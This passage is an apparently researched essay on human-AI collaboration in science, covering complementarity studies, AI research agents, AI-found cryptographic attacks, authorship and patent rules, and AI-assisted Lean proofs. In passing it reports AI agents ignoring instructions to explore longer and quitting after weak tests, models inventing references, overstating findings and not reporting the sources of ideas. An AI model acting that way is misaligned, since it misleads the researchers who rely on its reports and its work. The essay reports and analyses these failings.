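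People also improved on questions the model couldn't answer by itself, so they weren't just copying it. On questions that the person and the model would probably both have gotten wrong alone, pairs did about 5 points better than they would have by always following the more accurate of the two. The person may have noticed a mistake in the model's reasoning, or the model may have answered a smaller question that the person thought to ask.

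Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's answer and an explanation but couldn't reply. On average, these human-AI pairs also did better than either the person or the AI alone. But the gain came almost entirely from people accepting the AI's advice when it was right, and on every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. Complementarity can therefore result from deferring to an authority without collaborating, so to detect collaboration, researchers have to look at what happens when the AI is wrong.

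People whose messages took more account of what the model knew and could do got better results with it, but they were no better at answering questions alone. A language model rated how much the messages did this, and Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that these users may simply have written clearer prompts. Current models would probably answer far more of the questions unaided than GPT-4o did, leaving their users less to add.

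### Complementarity as evidence of reliability

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that designers shouldn't treat complementarity as the score to maximise. Researchers can calculate it only once they know the right answers, so it can't help the chemist decide whom to believe about today's reaction. It also measures only whether the pair does better than either alone. If she were right 30% of the time, the system 35% and the pair 40%, they would achieve complementarity and still be wrong about most reactions. An overall gain can hide losses for some groups of patients. And on the usual yes-or-no definition, a one-point gain that adds an hour per case counts as much as a ten-point gain that adds a minute.

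One proposal is to count a record of complementarity as evidence that a way of working together is reliable. It builds on computational reliabilism, the form of reliabilism that Durán and Formanek apply to opaque systems. On this account, a patient is justified in accepting what a doctor and an AI system conclude if the interaction between them is reliable for that task. Other evidence of reliability is that the doctor and the AI meet the standards of their field, for instance by proving accurate on new kinds of patients, and that the hospital trains its staff, monitors errors and tells users when the software changes.

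Complementarity, in which a human and an AI system together do better than either alone, is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A doctor who always deferred to a perfect AI would be part of a perfectly reliable process, even though no pair can do better than that AI alone. A pair that is right 40% of the time has complementarity if each member alone is right less often, but it is still unreliable.

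It is less clear what complementarity adds once the patient knows how often the pair is right. If a doctor and an AI system together are right 88% of the time, that seems to be what matters to the patient, regardless of whether each alone would have scored 79% or 88%. The comparison matters more to the hospital, which has to decide whether to pay for both. Ferrario and colleagues could reply that doing better than either member alone is a sign that the two catch each other's errors, which should protect the patient in unusual cases. But the pairs in the one-way experiment did better than either member alone without catching the AI's errors. A record of the errors each party had caught would be better evidence that each corrects the other.

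This proposal also reduces the need to treat the human and the AI as a joint knower. Ferrario and colleagues appeal to the extended mind to justify assessing the two as a unit, but we assess many units without assuming that they form a mind. For example, the reliability of a blood test can depend on how a nurse, a courier and a machine work together.

### Trust in an expert whom AI corrects

People who depend on a human and an AI system working together may not treat a corrected error as evidence that the process works. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people play a student planning courses with a human advisor. In half the versions, the student chose an invalid course and the advisor missed the problem at first. The advisor then found it in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check, or received a warning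 from an AI assistant monitoring the conversation. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule but could not check it.

Participants who saw the advisor miss something rated the advisor's expertise, integrity and goodwill lower and were less willing to use the advisor again. They trusted the AI assistant that caught the mistake no more than one that had no mistake to catch. Whether the advisor called on the AI or the AI intervened automatically made no reliable difference.

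The participants' reaction to the advisor was reasonable, since missing an invalid course is evidence of carelessness. One successful correction is also weak evidence that an assistant is reliable. The study measured trust, not accuracy, and the stakes were low. The AI was also always right when it intervened, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to an assistant that raised false alarms. But if clients punish experts for every correction they see, experts have a motive to hide the corrections. Clients would then lose some of the best evidence of how well the expert and the AI work together.

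### What people contributed to two research projects

Nobody can calculate complementarity for most research, because there are no known correct answers to check against and nobody runs the same project with the human alone, the AI alone, and both together, but we can still ask what the human contributed.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on machine learning. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and rented computers. They surveyed the literature, fixed almost every technical fault and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors had supplied the questions and helped set the budgets. During the work, people fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. The original authors then graded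 the agents' two papers as conference reviewers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first hypotheses were similar to the authors', but the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers found many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. The agents finished with more than half of their usage budget unused. The authors knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches, and two papers are a small sample. However, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same ways.

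This was close to a test of AI alone, so it can't show that a human and an AI together would have done better. It does suggest that a human partner could have helped, for example by telling the agent after five hours that one small experiment wasn't enough to draw a conclusion.

The human researcher contributed little technical knowledge to the attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find an attack that halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the attack cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38. The researcher, the only one who worked with Claude, wasn't an expert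 in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

Here AI agents argued with each other, as the chemist had argued with her system. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), from Leiden University, which had helped to develop HAWK, describes Claude as having "helped" to discover the attack. By Anthropic's account, the researcher is more accurately described as the helper.

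Anthropic's other result suggests that even non-technical help can matter. A second researcher asked Claude to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Claude's first attempts found nothing, and it wrote that there was "nothing easy to find". The researcher told it that models give up because they think such problems are impossible, and later ruled out easy attacks and a change of target. None of these messages contained cryptography, but Claude later found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. It also had more time and a better setup by then, so the messages may not fully explain the result. Still, the researcher insisted on a higher standard, which the agents in the two rejected projects lacked.

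### Whether the human role is shrinking

A standing instruction might replace that kind of insistence if agents followed it, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ignored instructions to explore for longer.

Choosing the question may not need a person either. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) built a system whose only human input to the research was the choice of area. All five of its runs produced a finished paper. AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near workshop standard, which is lower than the standard of the conference Kirgis and colleagues used. But in earlier development runs, when the one or two sentences setting the area changed, the papers' topics also changed substantially, which suggests that a person can strongly influence what gets studied by writing very little.

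Checking results has become a larger part of the human's work. Claude took about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, calls verification the new bottleneck because models are even better at producing results that only look real than at producing real ones. The HAWK attack was an exception because anyone can run it on a deliberately weakened version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the key. When results are this easy to check, less of the checking needs a person.

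The same post compares research with AI to wading in a pond where the bottom suddenly drops away. The drop-off keeps moving outward, but beyond it the human still has to do the thinking. If it moved so far that Claude found attacks like these just as often without anyone's messages, complementarity would be zero. Someone would still have to decide whether to publish an attack and answer for the consequences, but would no longer help find it.

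## What journals, patent offices and courts allow an AI system to be

Journals, patent offices and courts have to decide how to classify AI systems even though philosophers haven't agreed on what a collaborator is. Nearly all of them call an AI system a tool, but for different reasons. The best-known authorship rules require an author to contribute substantially to finding a result and to answer for it. An AI system that found a result but can't answer for it therefore doesn't qualify, and a person who answers for the result but did little to find it may not qualify either.

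### The four criteria for authorship

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet four criteria, and anyone who meets all four should be named as an author.

| An author must | Could the chemist's AI system do this? |
|---|---|
| Contribute substantially to the design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data | Yes, by interpreting the spectra |
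| Draft the work or review it critically | Yes, if she asks it to |
| Approve the final version | Doubtful |
| Agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work | No, though it could help to investigate errors |

People would readily agree that a postdoc who had done what the system did met those criteria. A defender of the instrument view would say, however, that the chemist makes the first two contributions by using the system.

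Approval matters because a co-author can withhold it. The chemist could promise not to submit the paper until the system approves it. But if it objected, she could keep starting new conversations or switching models until she got a yes, which she can't do with a human colleague.

The fourth criterion requires an author to agree to ensure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the work's accuracy or integrity. If a reader doubts the copper diagnosis three years later, the system might still explain which peaks it relied on, provided the company still runs it. That would make the system partly answerable, but it can't promise to be available, and it loses nothing if the diagnosis was careless. ICMJE says it excludes chatbots because they can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work.

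ICMJE also says that anyone who meets the first criterion should get the chance to draft and approve the paper, and that research groups should not deny colleagues that chance to keep them from being authors. An AI system's contribution doesn't entitle it to the same treatment. A person who only analysed the spectra would appear in the acknowledgments, usually after giving written permission, because readers may take an acknowledgment as an endorsement. If an AI system analysed them, the chemist describes its work in the methods section, along with the spectrometer. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, a section added to the recommendations in January 2026, still tells authors not to list AI as an author or cite it as one.

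### The reasons publishers give

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, said in a 2023 position statement that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper. Because they aren't legal entities, they also can't declare whether they have conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. The American Mathematical Society has adopted the statement (AMS, *Use of Artificial Intelligence*).

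The two legal reasons are weaker than they look. Legislatures have made companies legal persons and could do the same for software, but this wouldn't make any system better or worse at research. The chemist's system may well have a conflict of interest if its maker has trained it to favour a partner firm's reagents, which is a reason to tell readers which system she used, no matter who is listed as an author.

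Repositories where researchers post papers before peer review put more weight on accountability (having someone to pursue if something goes wrong) than on answerability (an author's ability to defend the paper). All authors on bioRxiv and medRxiv, which cover biology and medicine, must be verifiable humans. According to openRxiv's *How we're approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026), they must also be affiliated with an organisation that the repositories can contact about alleged fraud or misconduct. Taken literally, this requirement also excludes a retired chemist with no affiliation, however well she can defend her paper.

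In January 2023 arXiv, a repository used mostly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, announced that a program can't take responsibility for a paper or agree to arXiv's terms (reprinted in UKSG, 2023). *Policies on Generative AI for Scholarly Writing* (Monperrus) quotes arXiv's rule that authors who sign a paper "each individually take full responsibility for all its contents", however those contents were generated. In 2026 arXiv added a possible one-year ban for authors who submit papers with clear evidence of unchecked AI output, Research Information reported.

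However, a person can sign far more papers than she can check. Monthly submissions to arXiv nearly doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and arXiv now limits how often anyone can submit. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI.

The publisher Springer Nature has the most detailed account of what AI may do. Its *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* sorts uses by colour. Polishing a paper's language is green. Stress-testing a research question, suggesting an experiment and contributing to reasoning are amber, meaning authors may use AI for them with human oversight and disclosure. Naming AI as an author and presenting its hypotheses as a human's are red.

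The chemist's argument about the oxidant would be amber. Springer Nature therefore permits much of what the participation view calls taking part in inquiry, but it also states that "AI is a tool and cannot be held accountable". Being unaccountable doesn't show that AI is a tool, because a four-year-old can't be held accountable for a scientific paper either and isn't a tool.

### Physicists who can't answer for the whole paper

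If AI systems can't be authors because they lack accountability, the same reason might seem to exclude many of the 99 physicists in Hardwig's example. Under ICMJE's rules for large groups, every author should be able to take public responsibility for the work and have full confidence in what the others did, which sounds hard for those physicists to do.

ICMJE requires authors to know which colleagues are responsible for which parts and to make sure that questions get an answer. It doesn't require each author to be able to defend every part. A physicist who has never seen the detector's software can meet this standard, because if somebody finds a bug, she knows whom to ask and can insist on a correction. CERN Courier reports that arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible, provided that they consented to be listed. Under that rule, she could be held responsible for the whole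 paper, including the software she has never seen.

If a physicist can be an author without understanding the whole paper, an AI system can't be disqualified for failing to understand the whole paper. The remaining grounds for excluding it are that it can't commit to answering for the paper or bear the consequences.

In a large collaboration like the physicists', ideally every part of the paper has some author who can explain it, so together they can answer for all of it. A chemist with an AI system may lack this. If the system read the spectra and no author can, the authors can't answer for the whole paper even together. Leaving the system off the author list doesn't solve this, and adding it wouldn't either unless the system could really defend its reading.

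### Results without an eligible author

The rules require authors to contribute to the work as well as take responsibility for it, which is difficult when AI does most of it. ICMJE says general supervision of a research group isn't enough for authorship, and openRxiv requires authors who use AI to contribute intellectually to interpreting the work. Somebody who gave an AI agent only project-management advice, as the researcher mostly did in the attack on HAWK, might fail both tests. They would probably pass if they checked and interpreted the result. But if the agent did that too, a journal would have to reject a sound result or accept an author who doesn't meet its criteria.

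In less extreme cases, there is an eligible human author, but the author list can still mislead. A reader who sees only the chemist's name may assume that the oxidant was her idea. Disclosure can correct this, but a statement that she used a certain model "for data analysis" doesn't reveal that the model found the flaw in her moisture hypothesis. On the contribution account of credit, such a paper misdescribes how the result came about, even if it follows every rule.

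Authors may also prefer not to disclose AI involvement. *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, from Retraction Watch, reports that COPE now lists undisclosed AI involvement among the grounds for retracting a paper. This makes hiding it riskier, but also gives authors who have already hidden it a reason never to admit it.

### A conference that required AI authors

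Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) argues that bans on AI authors encourage researchers to hide or minimise what AI did. The online conference, held in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its first author and allowed humans as co-authors.

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, 62 of them incomplete. Three language models reviewed the other 253, human experts assessed the 79 with the highest scores, and the programme committee accepted 48.

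The authors had to estimate AI's share of the work in forming hypotheses, designing and running experiments, analysing data and writing. AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of the complete submissions but only 14.9% of the accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better papers tended to involve people more. The evidence is thin, because 14.9% is about seven papers, and accepting these submissions at the average rate would have produced about eleven. Papers in which AI did more than half of the work at every stage were about as common among the accepted papers (55.3%) as among all submissions (56.7%).

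More than half of the submissions cited at least one reference that an automated search could not find. Authors also complained that the models overstated findings. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the AI reviewers, called a paper "technically flawless" although a human reviewer suspected it of reporting only the positive results. Its scores differed from the human experts' by an average of 2.73 points on a six-point scale, compared with 0.91 for GPT-5.

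Bianchi and colleagues conclude that human co-authors need to check the references carefully. So the AI systems were first authors, but people were still responsible for the papers' accuracy. The Agents4Science conference FAQ states that authors could not reply to reviewers or revise their papers. A reply or revision would have been the best chance to find out whether an AI author could defend or withdraw a claim.

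The organisers found that when people had no reason to hide AI's part in the work, humans contributed more to hypotheses and experimental design, and AI did more of the analysis and writing. Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals ask for a similar stage-by-stage account, which journals could do without accepting AI authors.

### Who conceived the invention

Patent law concerns who invented something, not who will answer for it. In the United States, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention, which means forming a "definite and permanent idea" of the complete, working invention in their mind. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains that a general goal or research plan is not enough. The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research, and the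 inventor must be able to describe it in detail.

A chemist who asks an AI system to raise the yield of a reaction has only a goal. If, after arguing with the system, she can say which oxidant to add, how much and in which solvent, she has a particular solution, and it needn't matter that some of it came from the system. The USPTO describes AI systems as "instruments used by human inventors", like laboratory equipment, and accepts that they may generate ideas. It relies partly on cases in which the helpers were human. In 1853, for example, the US Supreme Court held that seeking information from experts did not weaken Samuel Morse's claim to the telegraph.

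But Morse's advisers didn't hand over a finished telegraph. If a human adviser supplies the whole idea, the adviser is the inventor. Suppose the AI system gives the oxidant, the amount and the solvent in one reply, and the chemist only has to understand it. She now has the complete idea, but it's unclear whether she conceived it or only learned it. If learning it is enough, whoever reads the reply first could be the inventor. If it isn't, the invention has no inventor and nobody can patent it.

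In its earlier guidance, from February 2024, USPTO dealt with this by assessing the human's contribution using the Pannu factors, which courts apply to decide whether someone is a joint inventor. A joint inventor must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or putting it into practice, make a contribution that is not insignificant compared with the whole invention, and do more than explain what is already well known. USPTO withdrew this approach in November 2025, on the grounds that the factors apply only between people. If the chemist worked alone with an AI system, there is no joint inventor to compare her with. Rich and Borella (2025) regard this as a change of emphasis, not law, with examiners instructed to be more flexible and readier to grant patents.

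The question may seldom come up, because the USPTO generally presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. It will reject the claims if the chemist names her system as a joint inventor, but if she names only herself, it will normally accept that she is the sole inventor.

### The Thaler cases

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied for patents in several countries and named an AI system called DABUS as the sole inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that only a natural person can be an inventor, because the Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual".

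The UK Supreme Court reached the same result under British law in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023). It also rejected Thaler's argument that he was entitled to the inventions because he owned the machine, DABUS. But it said the case might well have gone differently if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool. South Africa did grant a patent naming DABUS as the inventor in 2021, without examining the merits of the application. The USPTO won't accept a priority claim based on a foreign application that names an AI system as the only inventor.

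Both courts interpreted the word "inventor" in a statute. Neither held that a machine can't come up with an invention, and neither relied on the machine's lack of accountability. So when a patent office calls an AI system a tool, it means that the system isn't a legal person who can be an inventor, whatever it contributed.

Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture, naming another AI system as its author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being" (Kamper, Lin and Holyoak, 2025, *Is AI-assisted Creativity an "Original Sin"?*). The court reasoned that many provisions of the Copyright Act make sense only if authors are human, such as the rule that copyright usually lasts for the author's lifetime plus 70 years.

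Cases are harder when a person did some of the work. Jason Allen used 624 prompts to make a picture with the image generator Midjourney, edited it in Photoshop and won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. The US Copyright Office refused to register it because the underlying image wasn't a human work. The Office had offered to consider Allen's own edits if he gave up any claim to the parts that Midjourney generated, but he declined. Kamper and colleagues therefore go too far when they call this treatment an "original sin" that no later human editing can remove.

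The Copyright Office considers whether a human had enough control over the particular words or image, while inventorship under patent law depends on who had the idea. Suppose the chemist works out the process, the AI system writes the paper from her notes, and she checks every line. She could be the paper's author under a journal's rules and the inventor of the process, yet have no copyright in many of the sentences.

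### Labels in software

Programmers record contributions in much smaller units than papers. In Git, the most widely used system for tracking changes to code, each change has a message that can name a co-author. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has by default added a line naming Claude, so the histories of many projects list an AI system as a co-author. The line doesn't imply that Claude approved the change or will answer for it. It also shows a commercial product's name to everyone who reads the project's history.

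In their documentation on AI coding assistants, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, ask contributors to credit an AI system with an "Assisted-by" line that gives its name and version. Only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code, and that person takes responsibility for the contribution.

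The kernel developers had separate labels for people who suggested, tested or reviewed a change long before they had one for AI, so they don't have to fit every kind of credit into a single list of authors. Still, readers can't tell from the label "assisted" or "co-author" how much the system did. It would be odd to say an agent "assisted" if it wrote the whole change after a person typed "fix this bug", or to call a program a "co-author" if it completed three lines.

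### Outsourcing the work but not the responsibility

Whoever signs off a change to the kernel is responsible for it, even if an AI agent wrote every line. Gubka, Mindt and Schneider (2025), in *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing*, defend a similar principle for research by people who enhance themselves with AI, for example through brain implants, and outsource some of their epistemic work to it. They argue that outsourcing doesn't diminish a researcher's responsibility for mistakes in the final product, although the group that designed, marketed and sold the enhancement may sometimes share that responsibility.

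One reason to accept this is that researchers could otherwise reduce their responsibility by checking less. If the chemist were less responsible for a diagnosis because she had left it to the system, she would have an incentive not to look at the spectra. Sharing responsibility with the maker needn't reduce hers. If a driver ignores a warning light and the brakes then fail because of a factory defect, the manufacturer's fault doesn't excuse the driver.

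The principle is less convincing if responsibility means blame. Suppose specialists had tested the system thoroughly, the chemist followed their advice, and the diagnosis was one of the rare errors. She should correct the paper and tell anyone who relied on it, but she may have done nothing wrong. Journals mostly need her to accept the duty to correct errors. They also have little power over the company that made the system, so if the company was at fault, she would have to seek a remedy elsewhere, such as in court.

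The duty to correct errors in a paper doesn't depend on whether the AI system is a tool. If a postdoc misreads a spectrum, the professor who signed the paper still has to help correct the error, even though the postdoc was a collaborator. Journals could therefore keep every rule about human responsibility and still allow the chemist to write that she and the system worked out the mechanism together.

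## How mathematicians record and judge the part AI plays in proofs

Mathematics is probably the field in which AI systems have contributed most. A later experiment may show that a mechanism a chemist worked out with an AI system was wrong, but mathematicians can sometimes settle whether a result is right within a day, because a computer can check every step of a proof. So mathematicians who disagree about how to describe an AI system's part in a proof often agree that the proof is correct, and their disagreement is about credit, understanding and responsibility.

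### Computers in proofs before language models

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of countries and used a computer to check each one. The checking took more than a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat all of it by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that anyone who accepts the four-colour theorem as proved has changed what counts as a proof. Before then, a mathematician could read a proof through and check all of it. Part of the evidence for this theorem was that a computer had run and given a certain output, which is closer to the result of an experiment. Tymoczko imagined mathematicians on Mars who so revere a genius called Simon that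 they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, although we have much better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon.

The computer Tymoczko described was therefore an authority, though a narrow one. Appel and Haken had designed the search, so they knew what every calculation was for. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner completed a version of the proof that could be checked by a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. With this version, readers no longer had to trust the original programs.

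Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, has for decades listed his computer as a co-author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. The name is Hebrew for "3B1", the model number of an AT&T computer he once used. Some papers name Ekhad as the only author. On the contribution account of credit this is reasonable, since the computer did calculations Zeilberger could not have done. But it ran programs he had written, and a reader who found a mistake would have had to contact him.

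### What Alpöge and Claude each did

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He said in a statement that he had discovered the proof "working with Claude" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*).

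Alpöge says he set the direction. He had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided the search towards a setting closer to the real problem, where they might work together again. He says Claude then went far ahead of him.

He gives one example that he expects will astonish other mathematicians. Stepanov's method proves a related hypothesis about function fields, which are systems of functions that behave in many ways like ordinary numbers. The method uses a function that vanishes many times over at the same points, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of that. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested using about √X lifts to study the primes up to X, or about a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million.

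In the terms of CoTrace, the program that traces credit through conversations, Claude shaped the proof as well as executing it. Alpöge admits that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics, and that parts of his timeline paraphrase a summary by Claude that might make no sense. He released a complete proof before he understood all of it, and promised to do his best to understand and explain it.

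The account comes only from Alpöge, who works for the company that sells Claude. His job might tempt him to overstate Claude's part, but he would also have a motive to understate it, because he had hoped since childhood to solve this problem.

Unlike the November proof, which was made public before it was understood, a result that Anthropic reported in August was examined first. Anthropic said that Claude, asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, had failed but had found a lesser result about the Riemann zeta function while trying. Claude offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the findings. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then examined the work to understand what was new.

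### How the Lean proof was checked

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a small program called a kernel can check. The next day, the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement describes four checks, each of which rules out a different kind of error.

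The first is whether the code states the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, shows how this can fail with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Someone could write this in Lean for all "natural numbers" and get a false statement, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement but would not accept any proof of it. There was little risk of such a mistake for the Riemann hypothesis, because its statement was already in Mathlib and experts had carefully vetted it.

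Second, dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Third, two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly the theorem in Mathlib. Fourth, several checking programs, some written by outside contributors and in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

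Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, both report using the coding agent Claude Code to help check Claude's proof. The agent started the checking programs and collected their output, but the programs determined whether the proof passed. Rubinstein also published the scripts so that anyone can repeat the work. This reduces the circularity of using Claude to check its own proof. One independent kernel checked all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that the main theorems depend on and found no errors.

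"Checked in Lean" doesn't always mean that a paper's main theorem has been checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of the 290, according to Xena, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who saw a paper with a Lean file could easily assume that the file verified the paper.

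### Who the prover was

People who agreed that the proof was correct, or at least newsworthy, still differed on whom to credit. The Associated Press headline *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) attributes the claimed solution to the employee, while The Straits Times headline *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) attributes it to Claude.

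| Source | How it described the proof or its discovery |
|---|---|
| Alpöge's announcement | Discovered by Alpöge "working with Claude" |
| Lean and Mathlib communities | "Alpöge's proof" |
| Rubinstein | "Alpöge/Claude proof" |
| Associated Press | Solved by an Anthropic worker "with the help of AI" |
| Harrison Dupré | Solved by a mathematician "using Claude" |
| The Straits Times | Solved by Claude, according to an Anthropic researcher |

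We shouldn't read a theory into each of these descriptions. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge and never mentioned Claude, but their task was to certify a proof, and "Alpöge's proof" may just mean the one he released. The Straits Times named Claude as the solver in its headline but wrote in its summary that Claude had "helped". Rubinstein put a slash between the two names, which doesn't show whether the two know anything jointly.

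The choice may depend partly on whether there is a person to name. When an internal Anthropic model wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, Xena's *FLT* (2026) credited the model and congratulated the company. When OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move, Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* described the solver as "an artificial intelligence start-up". In both cases the credit went at least partly to a company, which can accept praise and be held legally liable.

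Anyone with a large enough computer could check the theorem, but readers had only Alpöge's word for another claim in the announcement. He wrote that a full written version of the argument had come to more than 250,000 pages, and Harrison Dupré repeated the figure. Three days later Alpöge apologised and said it had been a joke, as Imperatrice (2026) reported in *« C'était une blague »*.

### Unclear credit and disputed credit

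The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and AI systems have solved some of them. One was to determine how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be the same distance apart. An AI system refuted Erdős's predicted answer by finding an infinite family of counterexamples. Northeastern Global News' *Who gets credit when AI joins the team?* says there was "no single mathematician to congratulate", because people had guided the search and the system had learned from human work.

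Credit for the Erdős result was more unclear than disputed, because there was no public account of who did what. Credit for the Riemann proof is clearer, because one person chose the problem, steered the work and said publicly what he had and hadn't done, though his account may be incomplete.

The Navier–Stokes result led to a dispute. Rumours about the proof's origins were circulating before OpenAI announced it, and the company denied all the allegations. Some mathematicians were upset that OpenAI had taken up the problem after hearing that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were making progress on it. András Juhász of Oxford says in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that racing to solve a problem others are working on is common in mathematics, whatever people now say about an open and generous community. But he considers it wrong for anyone to fail to credit an idea or to misuse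 something said in confidence.

Juhász adds that people sometimes take ideas without knowing it. A mathematician may hear a suggestion, forget the conversation and later have the same idea, believing it to be original. He compares this to a language model whose training data contained the conversation, though he doesn't claim this happened with Navier–Stokes. A Lean check can't detect such borrowing, since a proof compiles whether or not its main idea was somebody else's.

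In a remark quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, the mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo says that some examples found by Claude exploited work by Noam Elkies and by Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun. He objects that someone else had to reverse engineer the examples to discover this. Mathematicians are expected to acknowledge the work they build on. If the system can't reliably report where an idea came from, whoever publishes the result is responsible for finding out.

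Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams took on that duty for a proof about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. An internal Anthropic model had proved that 3SUM can be solved faster than many experts believed possible. The two computer scientists rewrote the proof, replaced parts that the model had needlessly invented, tried to supply the missing citations and strengthened the result. They stated on the first page that they had not come up with the proof.

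Vassilevska Williams also argues that the internal model was unnecessary. She and a student, Shyan Akmal, had tried the same approach by 2023 on cases where it didn't work. She says two simple prompts to publicly available models would have been enough, with Akmal's notes and two older papers attached. This is a rare attempt to test whether a contribution made a difference. However, she chose the attachments after seeing the finished proof, and knowing which old paper to attach may have been the hard part. If the internal model never saw Akmal's notes, they contributed nothing to its proof, although they show how close people had come.

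### What ordinary papers disclose

Famous problems are a poor guide to everyday practice. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) therefore opened every new arXiv submission in classical analysis and representation theory from 14 to 18 September 2026 and recorded what each paper said about AI.

| | Classical analysis | Representation theory | Both | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
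| No statement | 42 | 43 | 85 | 55.9% |
| Says that no AI was used | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI for language, typesetting or figures only | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.3% |
| AI for the mathematics | 28 | 25 | 53 | 34.9% |
| Total | 76 | 76 | 152 | 100% |

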